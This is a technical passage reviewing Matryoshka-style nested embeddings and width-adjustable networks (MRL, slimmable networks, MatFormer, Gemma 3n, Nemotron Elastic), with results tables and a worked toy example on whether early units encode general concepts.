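Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found more extreme cases among encoders that receive an instruction naming the task. The encoder gte-Qwen2 returns 3,584 numbers. With only the first two, it scored 76.34 on classification, while the smaller E5-large scored 75.69 with all 1,024. Four of the five classification tasks had just two classes, which a couple of well-chosen numbers might be expected to separate. These two were not chosen for the tasks, and random coordinates gave similar results, so the information that separates the classes must be present in much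 of the vector.

Other tasks need more coordinates. Cutting gte-Qwen2's embeddings to 128 coordinates lowered its clustering score by 0.8 points, and cutting them to 512 lowered its retrieval score by about 1.5 points. Tsukagoshi and Sasano relate these differences to intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. They estimated it from each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For gte-Qwen2 it was about 11 with clustering instructions, 22 with classification instructions, and 32 to 38 with instructions for retrieval or sentence similarity.

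Intrinsic dimension cannot be the whole explanation, however. E5-large's intrinsic dimension was about 40, far below 128, but cutting its embeddings to 128 numbers lowered its clustering score by about 13 points.

Redundancy also protects some uses of a vector much better than others. When Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final hidden vector in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 68% to 58–59%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 76% to about 1%. Which half they removed made little difference. A worked solution requires a long series of choices from a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, so small errors have many more chances to do damage than in a single choice among four answers.

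### Where prefix losses start to help

To test whether MRL improves on this, the same group (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026, *To MRL or not to MRL*) trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used prefix losses. They call their cut "random truncation", but it always removes the last coordinates. The ordinary encoder in each pair was usually slightly better until they removed about 80% of the coordinates, after which MRL had a growing advantage.

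For an embedding of 768 numbers, an 80% cut leaves about 150. The opinion-poll argument explains why the methods would start to differ in performance at short lengths. A sample of several hundred coordinates is already good enough that choosing it carefully gains little. Takeshita and colleagues also found that the early coordinates of the MRL encoders varied much more than the later ones, so prefix losses had changed how the embedding was arranged, even at lengths where they did not improve its performance.

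The 80% threshold may not apply to other kinds of model, since it was measured on small encoders trained on pairs of short sentences. In the ImageNet experiments described earlier, cutting an ordinary ResNet50 embedding by 75%, to an arbitrary 512 coordinates, reduced nearest-neighbour accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with about 0.2 points for MRL.

### PCA and short binary codes

PCA usually preserves more performance than random deletion when only a small number of coordinates are kept. In the table of half-length embeddings, it does better for all six encoders in classification and for four of the six in retrieval. For Contriever, however, PCA keeps 77.3% of retrieval performance, while random deletion keeps 87.3%. Takeshita and colleagues fitted PCA to 20,000 sentences from a dataset on logical inference, which may not vary in the same way as search documents.

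A fair comparison between methods should also count bytes, because quantization saves space too. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) compares ways of allocating a fixed number of bits. When its PCA-based method compressed gte-Qwen2 vectors to eight bits each, eight one-bit numbers worked better than two four-bit numbers for clustering, retrieval and sentence similarity, but worse for classification. Compression lowered retrieval scores the most. At 0.01% of the original storage, which is about 11 bits for gte-Qwen2, each of the five models lost more than half of its retrieval score.

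*Matryoshka Hash Representations for Model-Aware Compact Semantic Retrieval* (2026) compares encoders at 8, 16 and 32 bytes per document. The first three rows below subtract the average document vector, then keep only the signs of the first 64, 128 or 256 numbers. BGE is an ordinary encoder, while mxbai and nomic were trained with MRL. The last row uses a further training method designed for short binary codes.

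| Retrieval score | 8 bytes | 16 bytes | 32 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, ordinary | 0.188 | 0.351 | 0.504 |
| mxbai, MRL | 0.245 | 0.415 | 0.533 |
| nomic, MRL | 0.286 | 0.460 | 0.568 |
| nomic, trained binary code | 0.345 | 0.497 | 0.570 |

The MRL encoders beat BGE at every size, but both are also stronger before compression, so prefix losses explain only part of their lead. The two nomic rows share an encoder, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the extra training, which adds 0.059 at 8 bytes and only 0.002 at 32.

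### Adaptors trained afterwards

An adaptor is a small set of layers trained on top of a finished embedding model, which stays unchanged. *SMEC* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares its adaptor with two earlier ones. Search-Adaptor trains for a single output length, and Matryoshka-Adaptor uses prefix losses. All three start from LLM2Vec, a text encoder based on a language model.

Here too, the choice of method matters mainly at short lengths. With 128 numbers, the average score across the five retrieval datasets with listed scores is 0.520 for Search-Adaptor, 0.538 for Matryoshka-Adaptor and 0.557 for SMEC. With 1,536 numbers, all three average between 0.595 and 0.597.

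The original LLM2Vec embedding averages only 0.536 at full length, so training on data from the target domain improved the embedding as well as shortening it. The claim that SMEC compresses LLM2Vec 14-fold without loss on the Quora dataset therefore holds only against the original embedding, which scores 0.775, compared with 0.818 for the adapted embedding at 256 dimensions. Shortening the adapted embedding from 3,072 dimensions to 256 lowers its score by about 5%, from 0.865 to 0.818.

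### Sparse codes

A sparse code can be shortened without giving its units any fixed order. In *Beyond Matryoshka*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) train an encoder that turns a finished 2,048-number ImageNet embedding into 8,192 units, then keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss combines a term for reconstructing the original embedding with a contrastive term for telling inputs apart. A user can choose a smaller k to reduce the compute needed for search.

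With eight active units, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 62.2% for an MRL prefix of eight numbers. Both use the same number of multiplications, but the sparse code needs more storage because it must also record which units are active. If each index and each value takes 32 bits, eight active units need as much storage as 16 ordinary numbers. The next table rearranges the published results on that assumption.

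| Bytes per image | MRL prefix | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67.9% (16 numbers) | 67.8% (8 active units) |
| 128 | 69.5% (32) | 69.2% (16) |
| 256 | 70.2% (64) | 70.2% (32) |
| 512 | 70.5% (128) | 70.9% (64) |
| 1,024 | 70.6% (256) | 71.0% (128) |

At equal storage, the sparse code's large advantage at short lengths disappears. Tighter packing would restore some of it, since 13 bits are enough to identify one unit among 8,192. The sparse code still has a practical advantage because it doesn't require retraining the original network.

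Wen, Wang and colleagues also overstate how much accuracy MRL loses. They write that it lowers ImageNet accuracy by 5% at full length, but their own results show a loss of less than 0.1 points. In a test of matching photographs to captions, their sparse code with 256 active units beats an MRL prefix of 256 numbers, 71.4% to 67.1%. But the sparse code also has to store the index of each active unit. If indices and values are the same size, it takes as much space as the original 512-number embedding, which scores 74.4%.

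### What goes wrong inside Matryoshka training

Several recent methods try to improve the short prefixes, where MRL matters most. Zhang and colleagues argue that losses at different prefix lengths produce gradients of very different sizes for the same weights. Cosine similarity divides by the norms of the vectors, and a shorter prefix has a smaller norm, so its loss produces larger gradients.

For example, suppose all the coordinates are about the same size and there are prefix losses at the full length, half and a quarter. The gradients from these losses are then in the ratio 1:2:4. Weights for the first quarter of the vector get gradients from all three losses, a total of 7, while weights for the second quarter get them only from the full-length and half-length losses, a total of 3.

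SMEC trains one halving at a time, from the longest prefix to the shortest, and freezes the parameters for each length before moving to the next. In a test with the small encoder MiniLM, gradients varied several times more under MRL than under this sequential training. SMEC also learns which coordinates to keep at each halving, and stores embeddings from earlier batches to find more useful training examples. On eight retrieval datasets, sequential training raised the score with 128 numbers from 0.453 to 0.462, and all three changes together raised it to 0.485.

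These measurements show that the gradients are uneven, but not that the losses conflict by pushing a weight in opposite directions. Some unevenness also produces the order, since prefix losses work by emphasizing early coordinates. Adam rescales each weight's updates separately, which would remove much of any constant difference in gradient size.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026) identify a different problem in *MIC*, which is that short prefixes waste space when they repeat information found later in the vector or when most of their variation lies along a few directions. One penalty discourages prefix coordinates from correlating with later ones above a set threshold. Another encourages the coordinates of a prefix to have similar variances and spreads the embeddings over a sphere.

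The following averages cover the 14 datasets used to test BERT encoders. The ordinary model is SimCSE, which uses contrastive training without prefix losses.

| Length | Ordinary | MRL | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50.6 | 56.5 | 61.4 |
| 64 | 61.7 | 64.2 | 68.1 |
| 256 | 68.1 | 68.6 | 71.0 |
| 768 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 71.9 |

MIC gains 4.9 points over MRL with 16 numbers and 2.3 points at full length, so almost half of the improvement is unrelated to truncation. As in the results of Takeshita and colleagues, the first two columns show MRL well ahead of the ordinary model with 16 numbers, about level with 256 and slightly behind at full length.

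MIC's second penalty favors equal variance across the coordinates of a prefix. This works against ordering them by variance, at least in the inner layers where Nguyen and colleagues apply the penalty. Short prefixes still improved, so a good prefix does not need its variance concentrated in the first coordinates.

*MIPIC* (Phung, Vu and colleagues, 2026) argues that MRL supervises the output at each length but does not specify how the network should arrange information internally. Its method uses the full-length vectors to train each prefix to capture which words in a sentence matter most and how those words relate to one another. It also uses later layers to guide the training of earlier ones, so that useful information reaches the short prefixes sooner. The paper reports the clearest gains at the shortest lengths, on encoders ranging from TinyBERT to Qwen3.

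### How to detect an order

Good performance after truncation is not evidence that an embedding's coordinates are ordered. For example, the code-search model from *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* loses almost no performance when its embeddings are cut to a third of their length, but many ordinary encoders also lose little. Comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained without prefix losses would show whether those losses had helped. To test whether its coordinates are ordered, we need to compare different coordinates of the same embedding.

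The test compares the first m coordinates, several random sets of m coordinates, and the last m, all rescaled in the same way. In an unordered embedding, all should perform about equally well. If the most useful information comes first, the first m should beat the random sets, which should beat the last m.

At moderate lengths, the last coordinates are a better comparison for the prefix than a random set, because a random half of an embedding contains about half of the prefix, while the last half contains none of it. Random sets are still necessary because the last coordinates might be unusually bad while all the others are interchangeable. The test is most informative at short lengths, since redundancy can hide an order when m is large.

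Zhang and colleagues ranked LLM2Vec's individual coordinates by how much removing each one changed the similarity scores. The first half of the vector contained 50.3% of the most important half of the coordinates, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. The first 256 coordinates contained 17.4% of the top 256, compared with about 8% by chance. LLM2Vec was not trained with prefix losses, so the result mainly confirms that an ordinary embedding has little order, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a weakness of MRL's fixed cut-offs.

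Embeddings trained with MRL do pass the test. In *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026), a study of taxonomies discussed later, prefixes from three MRL models beat both shuffled and last coordinates, most of all at short lengths.

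## Networks whose width can be cut

Truncating an embedding saves storage and search time, but the network that produces it still runs at full size. To save computation too, engineers can train a network whose inner layers still work when only their first units run. A unit's position then determines whether the network computes it, not just whether its output is kept.

### What a cut does to the units that remain

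For example, a small network might take the colour of a patch as input, with red, green and blue each between 0 and 1. In its first layer, unit h₁ is the average of red and green, and unit h₂ is blue. In its second layer, g₁ = h₁ − h₂ and g₂ = h₂. A white patch (1, 1, 1) gives h = (1, 1), and a dark yellow patch (0.6, 0.6, 0) gives h = (0.6, 0).

| Patch | Full output (g₁, g₂) | Only the output cut | Both layers cut |
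|---|---|---|---|
| White | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Dark yellow | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If we truncate only the output, g₁ keeps its values and still responds more to yellow than to white. If we truncate both layers to their first unit, g₁ no longer receives h₂, so it copies h₁ and responds more to white than to yellow, even though its weight on h₁ hasn't changed.

The outputs of ordered codes and MRL embeddings are nested, so truncating them doesn't change the numbers that remain. A language model's vocabulary can be nested too. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) confirms that deleting the output rows for unwanted tokens leaves the other tokens' scores exactly the same.

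Cutting every layer gives nested computation instead. The first layer's remaining units are unaffected because they still receive the whole input, but every later layer receives fewer inputs, and those inputs may have changed. The first k units of a later layer therefore share weights across widths, but the features they compute depend on the width at which the network runs.

A designer could prevent this by removing all connections from later units to earlier ones. In the example, g₁ could then no longer subtract h₂, but g₂ could compute h₁ − h₂ instead. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026) does something similar with whole models. The smallest model runs in full and passes its output to the next larger one, so a single pass gives predictions at every size. The small model's units therefore compute the same thing whether or not the larger models run. The networks in the rest of this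 section do not have this restriction.

### Slimmable networks

Yu, Yang and colleagues wanted one image classifier to suit phones of different speeds in *Slimmable Neural Networks* (2018). The same small network, MobileNet v1, took 24 milliseconds per image on one phone and 1,507 on another. Each of its layers consists of channels, and each channel applies one learned filter across the whole image. A slimmable network can run with only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the channels in every layer. Halving the width halves both the input and output channels of most layers, so it cuts the computation by almost a factor of four, from 569 million multiplications to 150 million.

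In each training step, the network processes the same batch of images at every width on the list. The method then updates the shared weights once, using the unweighted sum of the losses. This is again a sum of prefix losses, with a prefix taken in every layer.

On its own, this procedure gave an accuracy of about 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to batch normalisation, which subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It calculates these statistics from the current batch during training, but at test time it uses running averages collected during training.

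A channel's statistics depend on how many channels feed into it. Over the two colour patches above, g₁ has a mean of 0.3 at full width and 0.8 when both layers are cut. If both widths contribute to one running average, it settles around 0.55, which is wrong for both. These errors build up from layer to layer. Training never uses the running averages, so the problem doesn't show up in the training loss.

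The solution is to give each width its own batch-normalisation statistics and its own scale and shift for each channel. These make up less than 1% of the parameters in most of the networks tested, and all other weights are shared.

Yu and colleagues also tried growing a network in stages. They trained MobileNet v2 at 0.35 of its full width, froze those weights, then added channels to reach half width and trained only the new weights. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.0%, while a separately trained half-width network reached 65.4%. The new channels fed into the old ones and changed their outputs, but the frozen weights could not adapt to inputs they had never been trained on.

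### From a few widths to any width

Training a slimmable network at eight widths instead of four hardly changed its accuracy, but such a network is reliable only at the widths used in training. Yu and Huang (2019), in *Universally Slimmable Networks and Improved Training Techniques*, found very low accuracy at other widths, even after recalculating the batch-normalisation statistics. An ordinary network also failed when they cut its width substantially.

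Truncating an embedding does much less harm than narrowing a network, because a similarity score averages over many coordinates and changes little when some are missing. In a narrowed network, each layer's output changes, so the next layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Yu and Huang want a network to work at any width from a quarter of its full width upwards. They start from the sum that a unit computes. Let y_k be the sum of the first k weighted inputs and y_n the sum of all n. They state that the error |y_n − y_k| never increases as k grows, so the errors at intermediate widths lie between those at the narrowest and the widest.

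This bound is false in general. If the weighted inputs are 2, 1 and −1, the full sum is 2. The first input alone gives 2, but the first two give 3, so adding the second input raises the error from 0 to 1. The total absolute size of the missing terms does shrink, from 2 after one input to 1 after two and 0 after three. The error can never exceed this total, but within that limit it can rise or fall as inputs are added. Yu and Huang note that their analysis covers only one layer. In a deep network, the individual terms also change with width.

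Yu and Huang use the bound to motivate the sandwich rule, under which each training step includes the narrowest width, the widest width and one or more random widths in between. They hope that improving the two extremes will also improve everything between them. In a test with three widths per step, they compared the rule with choosing all three at random.

| Top-1 error on ImageNet | Quarter width | Half | Three quarters | Full | Average |
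|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three random widths | 55.9% | 35.8% | 31.0% | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| Narrowest, widest and one random | 46.6% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 28.2% | 36.5% |

The sandwich rule improves the average, mainly because the narrowest network gets much better, but the middle widths get worse. The rule is useful if people will run the network at its narrowest or widest, but the experiment contradicts the idea that training those two widths is enough to make the middle widths perform well.

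The second technique, in-place distillation, trains the widest network on the true labels and the narrower ones on the class probabilities that the widest has just predicted. These probabilities carry more information than a single label, such as that a wolf in a picture looks a little like a husky. The method treats them as fixed targets, so the narrower networks cannot pull the widest one's predictions towards their own. Batch-normalisation statistics for the chosen width are calculated separately after training, and 1,000 images are enough for this.

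The main experiments use four widths per step and both techniques. The next table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each network misclassified.

| Network and width | Trained separately | Slimmable | Universally slimmable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1, full | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| MobileNet v1, 0.75 | 31.6 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| MobileNet v1, 0.5 | 36.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| MobileNet v1, 0.25 | 50.2 | 46.9 | 44.3 |
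| MobileNet v2, full | 28.2 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| MobileNet v2, 0.75 | 30.2 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| MobileNet v2, 0.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 35.0 |
| MobileNet v2, 0.35 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 37.8 |

These networks are small and old, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Sharing weights helped MobileNet v1 at every width but slightly hurt MobileNet v2, except at the narrowest width, where the universally slimmable version beat the separate network by 1.9 points. The separate networks' figures come from the original MobileNet papers, which used a different optimiser. Yu and colleagues could reproduce the full-width figures only to within half a point, so differences of that size are weak evidence about the effect of weight sharing.

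Replacing four networks with one saves storage but not necessarily training time. In *Joslim*, Chin, Morcos and Marculescu (2020) put the training time of a slimmable network at about four times that of the largest network alone. They also dropped the rule that every layer must keep the same fraction of its channels. Their method alternates between searching for a good width for each layer and training the shared weights for a few steps. It raised MobileNet v2's accuracy by up to 1.7 points for the same amount of computation.

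Small networks that score search results can also be slimmable. Alkawaas and MacAvaney (2026), in *The Matryoshka Hypencoder*, start from a system that turns each query into a six-layer network, which takes a document's vector and returns a relevance score. They fine-tuned the system so that these networks work at widths of 128, 256, 512 and 768. Cutting the width from 768 to 256 reduced the parameter count sevenfold, while nDCG@10 went from 0.734 to 0.741 on one web-search test and from 0.723 to 0.728 on another. Performance fell slightly on some unfamiliar subjects, such as finance, and training failed to converge when they included widths of 64 and 32.

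### MatFormer and Gemma 3n

A transformer layer has an attention block, whose heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block expands each token's vector into a hidden layer, often four times as wide, and then compresses it again. *MatFormer* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, orders the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks so that users can run the first eighth, quarter, half or all of them. In the main version, the number of heads and the length of the vector passed between layers stay the same.

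This design disturbs the remaining units less than a slimmable network does. Given the same input, a feed-forward block's first m hidden units have the same activations whether or not the others run, and the cut only removes the others' contributions from the block's output. The kept units in the first layer therefore have the same activations at every size. From the second layer on, the input lacks the contributions of units cut in earlier layers, so the kept units' activations can change.

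The model learns the order from scratch. Each training step draws one of the four sizes at random and updates only the weights that size uses, much as nested dropout trains on randomly truncated codes. The main test compared a nested language model of 850 million parameters with four separately trained models of matching sizes. The nested model had a lower validation loss at all four sizes and higher average scores on 25 language tasks.

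That is a good result, but the smaller nested sizes had an advantage. Each size received about as many training tokens as its separate counterpart, so training the nested model took roughly as much compute as training all four separate models. The first eighth of the hidden units belongs to every size, so these units trained on about four times as many tokens as those in the smallest separate model. The comparison is fair for someone who wants all four sizes, but it does not show whether the small nested model would still be better than a separate one trained for four times as long.

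Users can also choose a different size for each layer, which *MatFormer* calls Mix'n'Match. With 55% of the full model's computation, a mixed model lost about one point of accuracy, while the model that ran a quarter of the hidden units in every layer lost about two. Unlike slimmable networks at new widths, the mixed models worked even though their combinations of sizes never occurred in training. One likely reason is that each layer still ran at a width used in its training. The full-length vector between layers probably helps too.

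Transformers usually normalise each vector using only that vector's own values, so they have no running averages that could become inaccurate when the width changes. But cutting a block's width still makes its output smaller. *EDWARD-NMT* (2026), a translation model with nested feed-forward units, compensates by multiplying the output by √(M/D) when D of a block's M units run, so at quarter width the output is doubled. The paper states that this keeps the output's expected squared size constant. That holds if the units contribute equally and independently, which is doubtful when training concentrates the most useful information in the early ones.

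Google used the MatFormer design in Gemma 3n, a family of open models for phones and laptops. The larger model, E4B, contains the parameters of the smaller one, E2B, according to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*. Google optimised both in the same training run, according to *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025). Developers can build intermediate sizes by setting each feed-forward block to between 8,192 and 16,384 hidden units and skipping some layers. Sanseviero and Ballantyne describe MatFormer as extending Matryoshka learning to "all transformer components", but Gemma 3n's smaller sizes come mainly from cutting feed-forward units and whole layers. The release did not include switching between sizes while the model runs.

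Sanseviero and Ballantyne plot test scores for the intermediate sizes but do not compare E2B with a separately trained model of the same size, so Gemma 3n shows that the method is practical but not how much performance is lost by nesting. Google may not have continued with the method. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate pre-training set-ups for the new E2B and E4B, on 4,096 and 6,144 chips, and gives them different patterns of attention layers. This suggests that Google trained the two models independently.

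### Ranking the parts of a finished model

NVIDIA's elastic language models start from a finished model and decide the order before the nested training begins. Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron Elastic*, took a reasoning model with 12 billion parameters and produced versions with 9 and 6 billion inside it. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which summarise earlier text in a state of fixed size. The method has three stages:

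1. Run the model on 1,024 text samples, give each part an importance score and sort the parts by score. The parts are attention heads, feed-forward units, Mamba heads and their channels, the coordinates of the vector passed between layers, and whole layers.
2. Train a small network, the router, to choose how many parts of each kind to keep for a given model size.
3. At the same time, train the shared weights at all three sizes to reproduce the predictions of the original model.

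The ranking mixes several kinds of order. A feed-forward unit's score is the total absolute size of its activations, so it can rank high by responding strongly or often. A layer's score is how much the model's output changes when that layer is removed, which is closer to a measure of usefulness. Neither score measures how general a concept the unit or layer represents.

Training in the third stage, on 110 billion tokens, adapts the weights to the cuts. Sorting by importance alone does not make a small version work well, as the damage to Llama models in Moriello and colleagues' tests showed. The next table gives the average score on six tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

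| Parameters | Elastic model | Separate Nemotron Nano v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 70.61 | – |
| 9 billion | 75.95 | 75.99 |
| 12 billion | 77.41 | 77.38 |

The two larger sizes match their separate counterparts on average, though the 12-billion version scored 3.3 points higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 2.3 lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. The separate 9-billion model was compressed from the 12-billion one, so the comparison at that size is between two ways of shrinking a model, not between nesting and training from scratch. There was no separate 6-billion model for comparison.

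There was also a trade-off between the sizes during training. When all three received equal shares of the long-text stage, the full model scored 72.3% on AIME 2025. When it received half of that stage and the smallest version only a fifth, the full model scored 75.8%, but the smallest version fell from 55.3% to 53.8% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. AIME has only 30 questions, so the 3.5-point gain is about one question, although the scores average several attempts.

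Taghibakhshi and colleagues report that their elastic method uses 360 times fewer tokens than training the two smaller models from scratch, which they estimate would take 40 trillion. The 360-fold figure excludes the training of the finished 12-billion-parameter model that the method starts from. The fairer comparison is with compressing that model separately to each size, which they estimate would take 750 billion tokens, about seven times as many as their method used.

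The successor adds mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, rank each expert by the average size of its contribution on the tokens that use it, so that its importance doesn't depend on how often it is used. An expert that handles 1% of tokens but contributes a lot to them can rank above one that handles half of all tokens and contributes little.

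The researchers produced nested versions with 23 and 12 billion parameters from a model with 30 billion. The full-size version roughly matched the original. The abstract states that every nested model matches or beats independently trained baselines of comparable size, but according to a note to the memory comparison, standalone versions at 23 and 12 billion were never trained. The closest outside comparison is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a somewhat larger model from a different developer. The 23-billion version scored higher than Qwen3 on AIME 2025 (85.6% to 80.0%) but lower on MMLU-Pro (76.1% to 81.1%). The 12-billion version did much worse than the original on GPQA, scoring 57.4% compared with 73.1%.

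Nesting also lets a system change size partway through a task. Taghibakhshi and colleagues tested using the 23-billion-parameter version for reasoning and the 30-billion-parameter version for writing the answer. Over a wide range of time budgets, this gave a better balance of accuracy and speed than using one fixed size.

### What the early units represent

Researchers seem to have studied very little about what the first units of these networks represent, concentrating instead on accuracy, speed and memory. The clearest exception is a short analysis by Yu and colleagues, who found the images that most activated one channel of a slimmable MobileNet v1 at each width. At quarter width, the channel responded mainly to white, and its response shifted towards yellow as the network got wider.

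White is full red, green and blue, and yellow is full red and green without blue, so the channel may have gained an input that let it exclude blue, as g₁ does in the example above. That is a guess, because they did not trace the connections. They also compared the batch-normalisation values for the different widths and found that these were close in early layers and grew further apart in later ones, as we would expect if each layer passes its changes on to the next.

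One channel is too few to estimate how often units change their role. It is also not evidence about generality, since white is not a broader category that includes yellow. A proper study would follow many units across widths and test whether the early ones respond to broader categories than the late ones. It would also repeat the training several times to check whether the same features come first each time.

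Indirect evidence suggests that the changes are often modest. In *MatFormer*, the smaller language models chose the same next token as the full model up to 11.5% more often than separately trained models did. In a more demanding test of the image version, a smaller network encoded the query and the full network encoded the database. Accuracy was close to zero with separately trained networks, because their vectors were unrelated, but nested networks lost less than half a point when the query encoder used 40% less computation.

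Both results concern the network's outputs, and two networks can produce the same output while their individual units behave differently. Taghibakhshi and colleagues also compared the cache states, which the attention and Mamba layers store for earlier tokens, and found them highly consistent across the three sizes. All three models started from the same trained network and were trained to imitate it, so their similarity is unsurprising. Networks that learn their order from scratch may differ more between widths.

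## When order should follow generality, and when it should not

Many papers assume that the first units of an ordered representation stand for the most general concepts. *Peeling the Matryoshka* states that MRL embeddings concentrate coarse meaning in their early dimensions "by design". *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason in its description of Matryoshka sparse autoencoders. Short prefixes have to reconstruct the input by themselves, so they learn general concepts, and later units add specific ones. This reasoning is correct only for some data and some losses.

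### What makes one concept more general than another

Concept A is more general than concept B if everything that falls under B must also fall under A, but not the other way round. "Animal" is more general than "bird", and "bird" is more general than "canary". A taxonomy is a collection of such is-a relations. A concept may have several parents; a guide dog, for example, is both a dog and a working animal. A taxonomy does not include part-whole relations, since a wheel is part of a car but not a kind of car.

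This definition leaves many pairs unranked. Neither "reptile" nor "oak" includes the other, so neither is more general. We could compare them by counting levels from the top of the taxonomy, but the count depends on how finely someone divided each branch. Inserting "vertebrate" between "animal" and "bird" moves "bird" down a level without changing what it means.

A coordinate often represents a contrast, such as animal versus plant, rather than a single concept. One contrast is more general than another if the category it divides includes the category the other divides. For example, animal versus plant is more general than bird versus fish because it divides living things, while bird versus fish divides only animals.

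Ordering concepts by frequency is different from ordering them by generality. The family albums contain more dogs than reptiles, but neither concept includes the other, so neither is more general. If every reptile in an album is a tortoise, "reptile" and "tortoise" apply to exactly the same photographs, and nobody could tell from those photographs which of the two a unit represents.

A concept can also be useful in many tasks without being general. A unit that detects the word "not" helps a model judge reviews, answer questions and check contracts, but it represents something very narrow.

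General categories are usually easier to classify, partly because there are fewer of them to choose from. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) trained a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right one of three broad groups: artifacts, animals and everything else. This raised accuracy from 79% to 97.7%. Using three random groups of the same sizes raised it to 87.6%, because a wrong class often lands in the right group by luck. Almost half of the improvement therefore came from having fewer possible answers.

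A claim about generality has to specify a taxonomy. Otherwise, every property counts as more general than its combination with any other, as "bright photograph" includes "bright photograph of a canary". The brightness of a photograph has no place in a taxonomy of living things, because canaries and oaks can both appear in bright or dark pictures. If a unit for brightness comes first, its position is due to something other than generality in that taxonomy.

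### The argument from prefix losses

The argument that prefix training puts general concepts first has three premises:

1. Early units belong to more prefixes than later ones.
2. Early units therefore represent whatever lowers the loss most.
3. General distinctions lower the loss most.

Premise 1 is true by construction, except for units in the same block when training uses only a few lengths.

Premise 2 holds exactly for a linear autoencoder with squared error. It is less certain for deep networks, where the best long code may not extend the best short one.

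Premise 3 is about the data and the loss, because the training method does not use a taxonomy. The same method can put a general distinction first on one dataset and last on another.

### Two animals and two plants

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of canaries, salmon, oaks and roses, with three measurements for each item. The animal–plant contrast has size a, and the canary–salmon and oak–rose contrasts each have size b.

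| Item | Animal–plant | Canary–salmon | Oak–rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | a | b | 0 |
| Salmon | a | −b | 0 |
| Oak | −a | 0 | b |
| Rose | −a | 0 | −b |

Each measurement has mean zero, so its variance is the mean of its squared values. The variance is a² for the animal–plant contrast and (b² + b² + 0 + 0)/4 = b²/2 for each of the others. The measurements are uncorrelated, so they are the principal components. A linear autoencoder trained on every prefix length therefore puts the animal–plant contrast first only if a² is greater than b²/2.

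If a = b = 1, the variances are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the general contrast comes first. Raising b to 2 changes the variances to 1, 2 and 2, and the general contrast then comes last, even though the taxonomy and the training method are the same.

Geometrically, the condition means that the general contrast comes first exactly when the two animals are closer to each other than to the plants. The squared distance between a canary and a salmon is 4b², and between a canary and an oak it is 4a² + 2b². With a = 1, these are 4 and 6 when b = 1, but 16 and 12 when b = 2, so the general contrast comes first only in the first case.

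The variance of a within-pair contrast is b²/2 instead of b² because the contrast is zero for half of the items. General contrasts have an advantage here because they apply to more of the data, but the size of this advantage depends on how common each item is. Suppose a = b = 1 but animals make up 90% of the items, with equal numbers of canaries and salmon. The animal–plant variance falls to 0.36 because most items are on the same side, and the canary–salmon variance rises to 0.9. The narrower contrast then comes first, as it does whenever animals make up more than three quarters of the data.

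An irrelevant property can come before both. Suppose the items are photographs, half of each kind are bright and half are dark, and brightness adds a fourth measurement of +c or −c. Its variance is c², with no halving, because brightness varies among all the items. With equal numbers of each item and a = b = 1, brightness comes second if c = 0.9 and first if c = 2, when it explains two thirds of the total variance.

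When the general contrast comes last, a short prefix may still reveal which items are animals. With b = 2 and no brightness, the first unit could be the canary–salmon contrast, with values of 2 and −2 for the animals and 0 for both plants. A nonlinear classifier could identify the plants by their zeros. But the two within-pair contrasts have equal variance, so the first unit could also be a mixture that gives canaries and oaks one value and salmon and roses another, in which case no classifier could separate animals from plants using that unit.

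### What a classification loss changes

A classification loss rewards only distinctions that help predict the labels. To compare losses, suppose the first unit can hold just one bit. The table shows how much the loss falls for each of three distinctions the bit could represent, with a = b = 1 and c = 2. The size distinction groups canaries and roses as small, and salmon and oaks as large.

| Training loss | Animal or plant | Small or large | Bright or dark |
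|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Classification: animal or plant | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification: small or large | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Classification: which of the four | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Brightness does not affect any of the classification losses, however large c is. With labels for animals and plants, the general distinction comes first, while labels for size lead to a first distinction that cuts across the taxonomy.

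The last row is the most relevant to real classifiers, which usually learn many specific classes. Knowing that an item is an animal narrows four possible answers to two, but so does knowing that it is small. All wrong answers are penalized equally, so mistaking a canary for a salmon increases the loss as much as mistaking it for an oak. Training on these labels therefore doesn't favor learning the general distinction first.

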